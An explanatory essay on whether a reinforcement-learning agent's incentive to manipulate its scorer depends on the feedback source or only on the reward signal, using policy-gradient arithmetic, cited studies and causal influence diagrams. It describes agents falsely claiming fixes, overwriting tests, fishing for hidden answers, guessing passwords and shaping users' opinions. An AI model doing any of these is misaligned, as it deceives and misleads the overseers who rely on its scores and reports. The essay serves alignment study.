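# Does an agent's incentive to manipulate depend on the feedback source or only on the signal?

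## Training signals, feedback sources and manipulation

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, or agent, by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more common. The scores can come from a person who reads the agent's work, a program that checks it, or another AI. In each case, the agent might learn to raise its score by manipulating the scorer instead of doing the task. For example, it might convince a person with a false excuse or edit a test script that it has access to. It is less clear whether using a person or a script changes the agent's incentive to do this, or whether only the scores matter.

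Suppose a developer gives two copies of a coding agent the same tasks. An engineer reads each of the first copy's answers and types 1 if the code works and 0 if it does not. A script runs the second copy's code against some tests and returns 1 or 0. The scores match for every answer. After several thousand answers, will only one copy have learned to manipulate its scorer?

The engineer and the script are *feedback sources*, and the numbers they produce are the *training signal*. The rooms have the same signal but different sources.

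### How a score changes an agent

An agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a coding agent built on a language model, the policy is the network with its current parameters, and the situation is the request plus any files the agent has opened. An *action* might be a single command or a whole written answer. An *episode* is one attempt at a task from start to finish. For example, the agent gets a bug report, opens two files, changes a line and submits. The *reward* is the number returned, here either 1 or 0.

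*Exploration* means trying actions that the policy does not already favour. An agent that nearly always writes loops still samples its answers from its probabilities, so it occasionally writes a recursive function. The score for recursion can affect training only when the agent tries it.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, sets out the usual way of turning rewards into a changed policy, the policy-gradient update. In its simplest form:

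change in parameters = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

or, in symbols, Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s). Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the learning rate (the size of the step), R for the reward, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The gradient is the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that the action just taken becomes more likely. The reward sets how far to go, and a negative reward reverses the direction.

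Suppose a toy policy with one parameter, θ, writes a general function with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise hard-codes an answer. At θ = 0, p is 0.5. If the policy writes the general function and scores 1, the gradient of log p is 1 − p, or 0.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 0.05 and raises p to about 0.512. A score of 0 would leave θ unchanged. In practice, developers usually subtract an average first, such as the mean score of the agent's other answers to the same request, so a 0 among several 1s makes the action that received it less likely.

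The formula has no term for who or what produced R, or for actions the agent never took. If neither copy ever opens the folder with the tests, no update directly changes what the agent would do there.

### Where the scores come from

*RubricHub* (2026) traces a shift in the feedback used to train language models, from human preference labels to objective checks such as unit tests, and then to written marking schemes for tasks with no single right answer. Developers have added the newer sources without dropping the older ones. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers.

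Human ratings often reach the agent indirectly. Developers collect people's comparisons of answers, train a second network (the *reward model*) to predict them, and use that network to score the agent's answers. Training can involve thousands or millions of batches of answers, far more than any group of raters could read.

End users are another human source of feedback, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) points out that a thumbs-up costs the provider nothing. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent called Composer, serves a version of the agent to customers, turns their responses into rewards, and ships an updated version as often as every five hours. The signal from a user can be as little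 as one bit. In the code-completion set-up of RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the reward is the editor's report of a success if the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion, or a failure if the user makes other edits or lets ten seconds pass.

Automated checkers are the main source of feedback on tasks where a program can verify the answer, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. The book *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making a task checkable whenever possible, partly because a program that runs tests "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can". However, an agent that can edit the program's files may still be able to manipulate it without flattery.

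Developers increasingly use AI judges for open-ended work. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a *rubric* divides quality into explicit criteria, a language model scores the answer on each, and a formula combines the scores into one number. For example, an answer to a tax question might earn two points for giving the right deadline and one for naming the right form.

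The distinction between human and automated feedback is therefore less clear than the two rooms suggest. A reward model is a program, but its parameters come from people's judgements, and a person wrote the test script. An engineer who glances at the test results and types what they show is doing almost the same thing as a script.

### Manipulation, tampering and gaming

*Manipulation* here means raising the score by changing the source's beliefs, state or inputs in ways its designers did not intend, instead of doing the task. The definition is broad because the question covers scripts as well as people. Convincing the engineer that untested code has passed its tests is manipulation, and so is replacing the test file with one that always passes.

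Much of the literature defines manipulation more narrowly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influencing a person's decisions by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds four elements in the various definitions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. These definitions suit research on what AI does to people. But a test script has no capacity to reason, so adopting the narrower definition would by itself settle the two-rooms question, because the agent in the script's room could never manipulate anything, however thoroughly it rewrote the tests.

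Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the *observed* reward, which the agent actually receives. One way they can differ is through *reward tampering*, which is inappropriate influence on the process that computes the reward. One of their examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to maximise the score directly. They exclude *reward gaming* from tampering, because the agent leaves the process alone and collects reward that a badly specified reward function already gives. For example, Jackson and colleagues mention a model that learns to split code into artificially small functions because a complexity metric,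 working exactly as written, favours them.

Manipulation falls on the tampering side, since it changes something about the source. The difference matters in practice because a more reliable scorer does not cure gaming. A judge that applies a rubric correctly will still reward whatever the rubric wrongly favours. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors by the AI judge from flaws in the rubric it applies. Even with a stronger judge in training, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the model from before training.

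When feedback comes from a person, it is harder to distinguish gaming a fixed preference from changing what the person believes, because the same action can do both. Suppose an engineer has always given higher marks to code with long comments. An agent that writes long comments is gaming that preference, but if the comments persuade her that it ran tests it never ran, it has also changed her beliefs.

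### What "incentive" can mean

Arguments about the two rooms can easily mix different senses of "incentive". As Carroll and colleagues use the term, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. The agent in the script's room therefore has an incentive to overwrite the tests as soon as it can increase its reward by doing so, even if it has never looked in the folder.

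A system may have an incentive to manipulate but not learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues list the possible reasons as too little data or training, too small a network, or a policy that settles on a decent strategy and never reaches the better one. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) also distinguish between the policy on which an algorithm would eventually converge and the direction in which each update pushes before then. An agent halfway through training may be moving towards tampering without yet doing any, and may never get there because its developers ended the run.

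Knowing which behaviour the scores favoured does not settle what the trained agent will tend to do. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever computations led to tidying. Turner argues that if the agent later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize it, because training never strengthened thoughts about buttons. Byrnes, in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, is more pessimistic. A penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, and he expects the agent to end up avoiding getting caught. Turner and Byrnes disagree about where training leads, but both treat the agent's motivation as something that needs its own argument, beyond the list of rewards.

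Anthropic's system card reports that cheating by Mythos 5.1 earned reward in about 0.06% of training episodes on a large family of coding environments. Attempts were far more common. On the environments the model shared with other recent models, Anthropic flagged attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials in roughly 20% of episodes. The two figures come from different sets of environments, so their ratio means little, but the model clearly made many attempts that earned no reward.

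A behaviour can also spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. Some of Anthropic's computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, which inadvertently rewarded guessing common ones. Anthropic then tested the model in containers where this fault had not appeared during training, and the model tried to guess credentials in every run. Anthropic interprets this as generalisation from the faulty tasks, but all the other production Claude models in the test did the same, so the result doesn't show that those tasks caused the behaviour.

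### Two intuitions about the two rooms

One natural view of the two rooms is that the source cannot matter, because the learning algorithm receives only numbers. The policy-gradient formula is the best support for this view. If the script replaces the engineer and every score stays the same, each update is identical, so two copies that start alike and see the same data end up alike. The engineer may be gullible, tired or fond of compliments, but these traits can affect the parameters only through the score she types. On this view, people who say that an agent learns to manipulate *a human* are adding an interpretation to what is only arithmetic.

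The opposite view is that the incentive depends on what the agent can affect. Williams and colleagues argue that training a system to maximise its reward inherently gives it an incentive to influence the source of that reward "by any means possible". Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and trains on the replies. It may learn behaviour that makes the user easier to please or more willing to give high ratings. The rating depends on the user's state of mind, and the assistant's actions can affect both.

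Modern agents also know something about where their scores come from. The update rule receives only a number, but the policy reads text and starts reinforcement learning knowing a good deal about how people test software. Anthropic found that at the start of reinforcement learning, most of Mythos 5.1's long coding episodes contained reasoning about a grader or reward, counting only cases where the prompt had not described the grading. In most of these cases, Anthropic does not think the model went on to exploit the grader.

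The phrase "by any means possible" needs qualifying. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system with little power to influence people will probably have no incentive to try, since changing them would be impossible or not worth the trouble. An agent likewise probably has no incentive to try to influence a script on a machine it cannot reach. Williams and colleagues expect any form of feedback, not only feedback from people, to be somewhat imperfect and gameable. Their principle predicts pressure on both scorers in the two rooms, but it does not by itself imply that the pressure differs.

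The story of the two rooms cannot settle which view is right, because it doesn't specify how the engineer and the script would have scored answers that the agents never gave. Suppose an agent had submitted broken code with a confident note saying that all the tests had passed. The engineer might have typed 1, while the note would have had no effect on the script's score. An answer that overwrote the tests might have received a passing score from the script but alarmed the engineer. If "the scores match" covers only the answers so far, the rooms can still differ a great deal in which answers would be rewarded next.

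## Three meanings of "identical signals"

"Identical signals" could mean at least three things:

- *Matching records*: the sources gave the same scores to the answers that the agents actually produced in a training run.
- *Matching local scores*: for each action that the current policy has a realistic chance of taking, the sources would give the same score on average.
- *Matching response functions*: the sources would give the same score to every possible behaviour, including tampering with the source itself.

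A source's *response function* is the rule it would use to score any behaviour, tried or untried. If each source scores a given answer the same way every time, two sources with the same response function must also have the same local scores, and sources with the same local scores will very likely produce the same records. The reverse doesn't hold. Most of the disagreement about the two rooms comes from arguing for one kind of match and drawing conclusions about another.

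### The sameness argument

The view that the source cannot matter needs only matching records, plus some assumptions about everything else in the two rooms:

1. Both copies of the agent start with the same parameters.
2. They read the same inputs, meaning the same requests, files and replies.
3. They use the same random seeds, so the same policy with the same input picks the same action.
4. Those actions receive the same scores.
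5. The update depends only on the parameters, inputs, actions, scores and seeds.

The two copies therefore still have the same parameters after one update. In the next round, they pick the same action, receive the same score and make the same update. By induction, their parameters are the same after any number of updates. Both copies compute θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, xₜ, aₜ, Rₜ), where θ is the parameters, U the update rule, x the input, a the action and R the score, and all of these are the same in both rooms.

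This argument is valid, and its conclusion is strong. The copies would be the same network, so if one tended to manipulate, the other would too.

The fifth premise is well supported, and not only for the simplest update formula. Lambert lists six common versions of the number that multiplies the gradient, all calculated from rewards, states and actions. Ringer's *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* goes further and argues that in ordinary reinforcement learning the model never receives the reward. The training process uses rewards to select parameters, much as a breeder might keep the dogs that sit on command without giving any dog a biscuit. Ringer still thinks human feedback can produce deceptive models, because people may reward behaviour that they would reject if they knew more, and training makes that behaviour more common.

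The premise requires the same learning algorithm in both rooms. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained a simple predictor to guess two random numbers. A deliberately bad guess for one number made the other easier to predict later. Ordinary gradient descent learned to make honest guesses. When the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst of several learners with copies of the best, the learners often made the bad guess, although the performance measure had not changed. A developer who replaces the engineer with a script and also starts choosing among several copies of the agent has therefore changed both the feedback source and the learning algorithm.

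Premise 3 is false on most hardware because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in language models' outputs to this dependence on order. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling at once, so other people's requests can change an answer.

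Engineers can remove the variation, at some loss of speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of a single test in normal mode, and exactly one in a deterministic mode that was about 34% slower on average. After further fixes to the training software, two independent reinforcement learning runs on an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves. These runs carry out the sameness argument on real hardware, though both used the same source. Without the fixes, two runs with the same engineer would also diverge, so rounding gives no reason to expect more manipulation in one room than in the other.

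The speed of the feedback source could also matter. Lambert describes training systems that fill each batch with whichever attempts finished most recently. If the engineer takes ten minutes to score an answer and the script takes ten seconds, the same scores could land in different batches and produce different updates. The developer could remove this difference by making the script wait.

The second premise, that the inputs are the same, is a more serious problem for agents that take several steps. In one of the simulated tasks that Williams and colleagues use, a user asks an assistant to book a ticket and replies to its message, and the assistant then writes again. A script in the user's place might return an error log, so the assistant's second message would respond to different text even if the final scores matched. Similarly, a coding agent that searches its file system may find a test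 script in one room and nothing in the other. A prompt that names the scorer can also change what the agent does before any reward arrives. The inputs are the same only if the source returns only a number and leaves no trace in anything the agent reads.

The induction depends most on the fourth premise, because it needs equal scores at every step, including steps after training has changed the policy. A thousand matching scores establish this only for those thousand answers. Anyone who argues that the agents will stay the same because the scores have matched so far is assuming that the scores will keep matching, which is the part that needs an argument. They will keep matching only by luck, or because the sources agree about whatever the agents do next.

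Even when the signals match perfectly, the sameness argument shows only that the two agents have the same dispositions now, not that the same incentives are present. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick it up at above-chance rates given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. Two identical networks pursue the same incentives, but one may be working with a test file that it could edit to improve its performance, and the other with an engineer who would notice manipulation.

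### Three actions and two scorers

Suppose a coding agent can respond to a bug report in only three ways. As before, a confident note fools the engineer, and an overwritten test fools the script.

| Action | Probability | Engineer's score | Script's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Only claim to have fixed it | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Overwrite the test | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

If the policy stays fixed, a batch of 20 answers contains only real fixes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. A developer who compares the sources on 20 answers therefore finds no difference about two times in three. With 500 answers, the probability falls to 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. On average, the first disagreement comes at the fiftieth answer.

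As long as every answer is a real fix, the copies stay identical. If the developer subtracts the batch's average score, the copies don't change, since every score equals the average.

Then one answer claims a fix without making one. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per action and turns the three numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no average score subtracted, the engineer's score of 1 raises the probability of a false claim from 0.010 to about 0.012, while the script's score of 0 leaves it at 0.010. If the developer subtracts the policy's average score of 0.99, the engineer's update almost disappears and the script's lowers the probability to about 0.008. Either way, the two copies are now different networks that can pick different actions from the same seed, so their records will also start to diverge.

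The average direction of these updates is more informative than any single one. For each action, the expected push on its number is proportional to

probability of the action × (its score − the policy's average score).

In both rooms, fixing the bug gets 0.98 × (1 − 0.99), or +0.0098. In the engineer's room, claiming gets +0.0001 and overwriting gets −0.0099. In the script's room, these two values are swapped. So when the bugs are easy, both copies mostly learn to fix bugs. Each source strongly discourages one form of manipulation but has little effect on the other, which fades more slowly.

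Now suppose the bugs are hard, so an honest attempt works only 30% of the time, and both sources score failed attempts 0. The average score drops to 0.304. In the engineer's room, the expected push is about −0.004 for honest attempts, +0.007 for false claims and −0.003 for overwriting. In the script's room, the values for false claims and overwriting swap. The copy in the engineer's room therefore drifts towards lying, and the copy in the script's room drifts towards editing tests. Because the example is symmetrical, their expected average scores rise together throughout, and a developer who watched only the reward curves would have little reason to suspect that the agents were learning different things.

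### Agreement on what the agent is likely to do

The table also shows why local scores have to match for each action, not just on average. Both sources give the policy an average score of exactly 0.99, but they shift it in different directions.

Common measures of agreement can miss this. The engineer and the script in the table disagree on 2% of answers, so the mean absolute difference between their scores is 0.02. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two authors scored answers from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, using the same rubrics as their AI judge, and found a mean absolute difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper concludes that the judge "accurately mirrors human judgment", which seems fair for the kinds of answers they sampled. But the difference between the engineer and the script is almost five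 times smaller, and they still reward opposite forms of manipulation.

Correlation is more sensitive here. The engineer's and the script's scores have a correlation of about −0.01, because they vary only on the rare actions where they disagree. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of correlation. It starts with a *base policy*, some ordinary way of behaving, and calls one reward a good proxy for another if the two correlate over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking happens when an agent optimises the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy had.

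One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a good stand-in for commute time. When an agent optimises speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes get worse. The researchers found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, in language-model training and in a small grid world.

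The definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount where the base policy rarely or never goes. Even with a correlation of 1, they can score an action that the base policy never takes completely differently. Laidlaw and colleagues compare a proxy with what the designer really wants, but the same mathematics applies to an engineer and a script.

Their remedy, penalising the agent for straying from the base policy, improved the true reward in every environment they tested. This suggests that matching local scores can be enough if something keeps the agent near the behaviour on which the sources agree. Language-model developers have long used a related penalty, which limits how far the trained model's choice of words can move from the original's. Lambert reports that this penalty has become less common as developers have moved to automatically checkable rewards, and that many have switched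 it off. In runs without it, agreement between the sources at the start of training is weaker evidence that they will agree at the end.

Human reviews and automated tests often give different results, even for ordinary work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, with an automated grader that runs tests on each proposed fix. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three of these projects to review fixes that had passed the grader. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. After METR adjusted for noise in the reviews, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score.

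Part of that gap arises because the tests and the maintainers check different things. Code can pass its tests and still be too untidy to merge. But The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, the kind of failure the tests were supposed to catch.

Programs can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, covering problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions, though this selection makes the figure a poor estimate for the whole benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, one reason is that developers often write a test to check one particular change, so it can reject a different change that solves the same problem.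 When such a test rejects an agent's honest fix during training, the agent gets a lower score than a careful engineer would give, which makes overwriting the test relatively more attractive.

### Agreement on every possible behaviour

If the response functions match, no difference in incentive can come from the rewards. The reason takes one line of algebra. Let μ_π(s, a) be how often policy π ends up in situation s and takes action a, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is then

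J(π) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · R(s, a),

summed over all situations and actions. If R is the same in both rooms for every situation and action, and actions have the same effects, J is the same for every policy. Any policy that manipulates the source earns exactly as much in one room as in the other, and so does any policy that doesn't.

This works only if the situation includes the state of the source. An agent that overwrites a test today also changes tomorrow's scores, and an engineer who comes to trust an agent may check its work less carefully next week. Response functions therefore have to match over whole histories, including the after-effects of tampering.

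In a simplified setting from Uesato and colleagues, the agent's observed score is δ + c, where δ is the source's honest verdict on the action and c is whatever the agent has added by corrupting the feedback, for example by pressing a button that increments it. Standard reinforcement learning treats the sum as the reward and favours the action with the highest sum. Two sources with the same honest verdicts can therefore create different incentives if one is easier to corrupt. If the sums agree everywhere, the rewards are the same even when one c comes from deceiving an engineer and the other from editing a file.

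So the engineer and the script would need to have the same weaknesses as well as the same standards. A false note that raises the score the engineer gives would have to raise the script's score by the same amount, and an overwritten test that raises the script's score would have to mislead her too. This could happen in contrived cases. If the script only forwards each answer to the engineer and returns the number she types, the response functions match because she is the only scorer. They nearly match if the engineer always copies the script's score, unless the agent can persuade her to type something else.

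The argument doesn't need the scores to be exactly equal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. A script that returns 10 wherever the engineer types 1 gives a reward function equivalent to hers, although the change of scale can affect how fast the agent learns.

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some two policies in opposite orders. They prove that if an agent can choose from all policies, including those that mix actions at random, every pair is hackable unless the two functions are equivalent or one of them gives every policy the same value. In the table, the engineer's rewards rank always lying above always overwriting the test, and the script's rewards reverse that order.

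Small differences can cause these conflicts. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to its owner. A scorer that gives 1 point for each clean room never reverses the owner's ranking of two combinations. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the owner prefers a clean kitchen (3) to a clean attic and bedroom (2.5), while the scorer gives the kitchen 1 point and the other two rooms 2 points together.

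The theorem guarantees only that the two sources disagree about some pair of policies. Those policies might differ just in how they indent code, and training might never come near either of them. To conclude that the agents have different incentives to *manipulate*, one has to show that the sources disagree about manipulative behaviour in particular.

With real people and programs, there are good reasons to expect that they do. Williams and colleagues list several flaws in people's feedback: people like answers that support their views, rate before the long-term effects appear, and often can't see what the agent did. In the booking task, the user never sees the failed booking call, so a false report of success can earn a good rating. A script that queried the booking database would not make that mistake, though it might pass an agent that had written a fake entry there.

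People also differ from each other. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* is one attempt to model this.

The 2026 paper simulates three annotators who respond differently to deceptive "trap" states. One gives scores close to the true cost, another consistently finds the traps mildly appealing, and the third scores them erratically, as a tired rater might. The agent then discounts rewards in states where the annotators disagree. Because the researchers chose these profiles, the simulation doesn't show how often real raters behave this way, but it does show that "human feedback" can cover several response functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that how developers collect feedback affects which preferences they observe. Replacing one engineer with another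 could therefore change the agent's incentives too.

### Reward models as stored human judgement

A reward model is the hardest source to classify as either human or automated feedback. No human rater is present during reinforcement learning to be tired, flattered or deceived, but the people whose comparisons trained the reward model may have been all three.

Lambert describes several biases that pass from raters into models this way. Raters may favour longer answers, put too much weight on how an answer begins, or prefer answers that agree with them. He also mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, given that this might encourage flattery. If the choice of rater affects the comparisons, it can affect the reward model's response function long after the rater has finished.

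In the three-action example, suppose raters read the agent's messages but do not run its code. They rate false claims as highly as real fixes, and the reward model learns to do the same. The agent is then under pressure to write false claims, as it was with the engineer. It exploits a belief the raters held when they made the comparisons, but nothing it does during this stage of training can change what they believe.

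The reward model's score for an overwritten test is harder to predict. If the raters saw 200 answers from the original policy, there is about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none of those answers overwrote a test. The reward model would then extrapolate from other answers, and its score could be high or low regardless of what the raters would have thought of an overwritten test.

A reward model adds its own errors to the ones it inherits. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the finding that prolonged optimisation against a learned reward eventually makes a language model write nonsense. The raters would presumably have rejected the nonsense if they had seen it. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, suggests a reason. Developers train the reward model to predict which answer people prefer, not on how good an agent it will produce. High accuracy on the raters'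 comparisons is evidence that local scores match, around the behaviour the raters saw.

Developers often deal with this by collecting new ratings on the current model's answers. Lambert describes contracts under which raters deliver comparisons in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and notes that Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. These rounds correct some of the reward model's mistakes, because raters see the strange answers it had been scoring highly. They also allow the agent to influence people again.

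This happens when raters see the agent's answers during training and their ratings shape its later rewards. A convincing false note might fool a rater in the third week. Her rating becomes part of the data for the next reward model, which gives higher scores to similar notes, and further reinforcement learning makes the agent write more of them. This can happen even if the agent has no long-term plan. If the developers instead collect only ratings of an older model's answers and then freeze the reward model, the current agent cannot influence the ratings in this way.

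New rounds also allow slower influence. An agent's answers might gradually lead raters to expect long comments, or to stop checking whether the tests ran, which would raise the scores of later versions. The reward for today's answer doesn't include that later benefit. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but may be hidden from the learner. A developer might reveal it by training several versions and keeping whichever one raters like best after each round, because that selection would favour versions whose earlier answers had made the raters easier to please.

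## Causal influence diagrams and influence over the feedback source

If two feedback sources have matching response functions, every policy earns the same expected reward from both. But the equation for expected reward has no variable for how a behaviour earned its score. An agent might earn a reward of 1 by making a false claim that changes what an engineer believes, or by overwriting a test to change what a script returns. Researchers represent this difference with *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs of an agent's choices, what those choices affect, and the reward.

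### Nodes, arrows and functions

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set out the definitions that later work builds on. A diagram has three kinds of node:

- A *decision node* stands for the agent's choice, such as which message to submit.
- A *utility node* stands for what the agent maximises, such as its score.
- A *chance node* stands for anything else that matters, such as the state of the code or the engineer's belief about it.

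An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The arrows can't form a loop, and none leads out of a utility node. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which marks something the agent observes before choosing. If a coding agent reads a bug report before answering, an arrow runs from the report to its decision. If the agent can't observe the engineer's mood, no arrow runs from her mood to its decision, even though her mood may affect the score.

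A *structural causal influence model* specifies how much one thing affects another, which the graph alone does not. It gives each chance or utility node a function that computes the node's value from a random term and the nodes with arrows into it. For example, the engineer's belief might depend on the agent's message and on how tired she happens to be. The decision node has no function until the agent's policy supplies one, and the model then gives a probability for every outcome. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total utility.

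The functions make it possible to ask what would have happened if a decision had affected the world through only one route. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects test results directly and through attendance. One can use a *nested counterfactual* to ask how students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online.

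### Instrumental control incentives

An *instrumental control incentive* is an incentive to influence a variable as a means of getting utility. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, there is one on a variable X, in a situation where the agent has observed pa, if for all optimal policies π*

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility under its optimal policy. The left-hand side is its expected utility when it follows the same policy but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, d. If the two differ, the agent's effect on X matters to how well it does. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. X has an instrumental control incentive if the first copy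 affects utility.

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node, meaning that the agent can affect X and X can affect the utility. Illness among the students affects attendance at the lecture, but the lecturer has no incentive to control illness because putting a lecture online doesn't make anyone ill.

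The path is necessary because the two sides of the definition are equal without it. If no path leads from the decision to X, a different decision would leave X unchanged, so the swap does nothing. If no path leads from X to the utility, the swap can change X but not the utility.

For the other direction, Everitt and colleagues construct functions that produce an incentive in any diagram with such a path. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The only optimal policy chooses 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, the utility falls to 0. So at least one set of functions gives the agent an incentive on X, though other functions on the same graph might not.

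### A recommender and its predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. This puts the user's opinions on a path from decision to utility, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence them. For example, the system might show posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

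To fix this, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward, just as an agent can't influence the ratings behind a frozen reward model. The prediction has to be about the original user, because a model trained on people who had already read a long run of posts could include the effects of changed opinions. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

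A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* gives an example where this works. A system suggests five posts one at a time, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but that click makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97, so a system that maximises real clicks shows pandas. If the system's reward is instead calculated as if the user's opinions had stayed the same, five panda posts score only about 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

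But removing the incentive doesn't remove the influence. If every available post changes the user's opinions, the system will change them whatever it picks. In their post, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) add that the variables left in the reward may be correlated with the one taken out. They imagine a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players. Losing to someone with an expensive sword can make a player overvalue that sword, but it can also teach the player about the game. If a developer stops rewarding the first effect but still rewards the second, and the two usually occur together, the system may act much as if it were trying to manipulate the player. *Agent Incentives* agreed in a reply that the lack of a control incentive doesn't protect a variable from side effects, and said that the word "instrumental" had been added to the name to make this clear.

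### The same messages for a reader and a script

Suppose a coding agent can submit one of three messages. In one case, the message goes to a hurried reader who never runs the code. In the other, it goes to a script that searches for "all tests passed" and gives most of the credit if it finds only "tests passed".

| Message | Work done | Reader's belief | Script's match | Score from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
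| "No change made." | None | Bug remains | None | 0.2 |
| "Fixed. 41 of 42 tests passed; one would not run." | Bug fixed | Probably fixed | "tests passed" | 0.9 |
| "Fixed. All tests passed." | None | Certainly fixed | Whole phrase | 1.0 |

The two response functions match for everything the agent can do, so the best policy is to make the false claim in both rooms.

The diagrams differ in what connects the message to the score. In the reader's room, the path runs from the message to her belief to the score. The false claim earns 1.0, but it would earn 0.2 if her belief were what it would have been after "No change made". Because these scores differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on her belief. In the script's room, the path runs from the message to the result of a text search to the score. The same calculation gives the same two scores, so the incentive there is on the search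 result.

The agent has no incentive to influence the code itself in either room. Its decision affects the code, but no arrow leads from the code to the score because neither source runs it.

The difference between the diagrams arguably comes only from how much detail they include. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post points out that a single arrow can always replace a node on a path without changing the model's predictions. Replacing the belief and the match result this way reduces both diagrams to an arrow from message to score, so the rooms look the same. This is the right level of detail for predicting what the learning algorithm will do, and people who think only the signal matters are arguing at this level. But someone who wants to know whether the agent is deceiving anybody needs a diagram that includes the belief.

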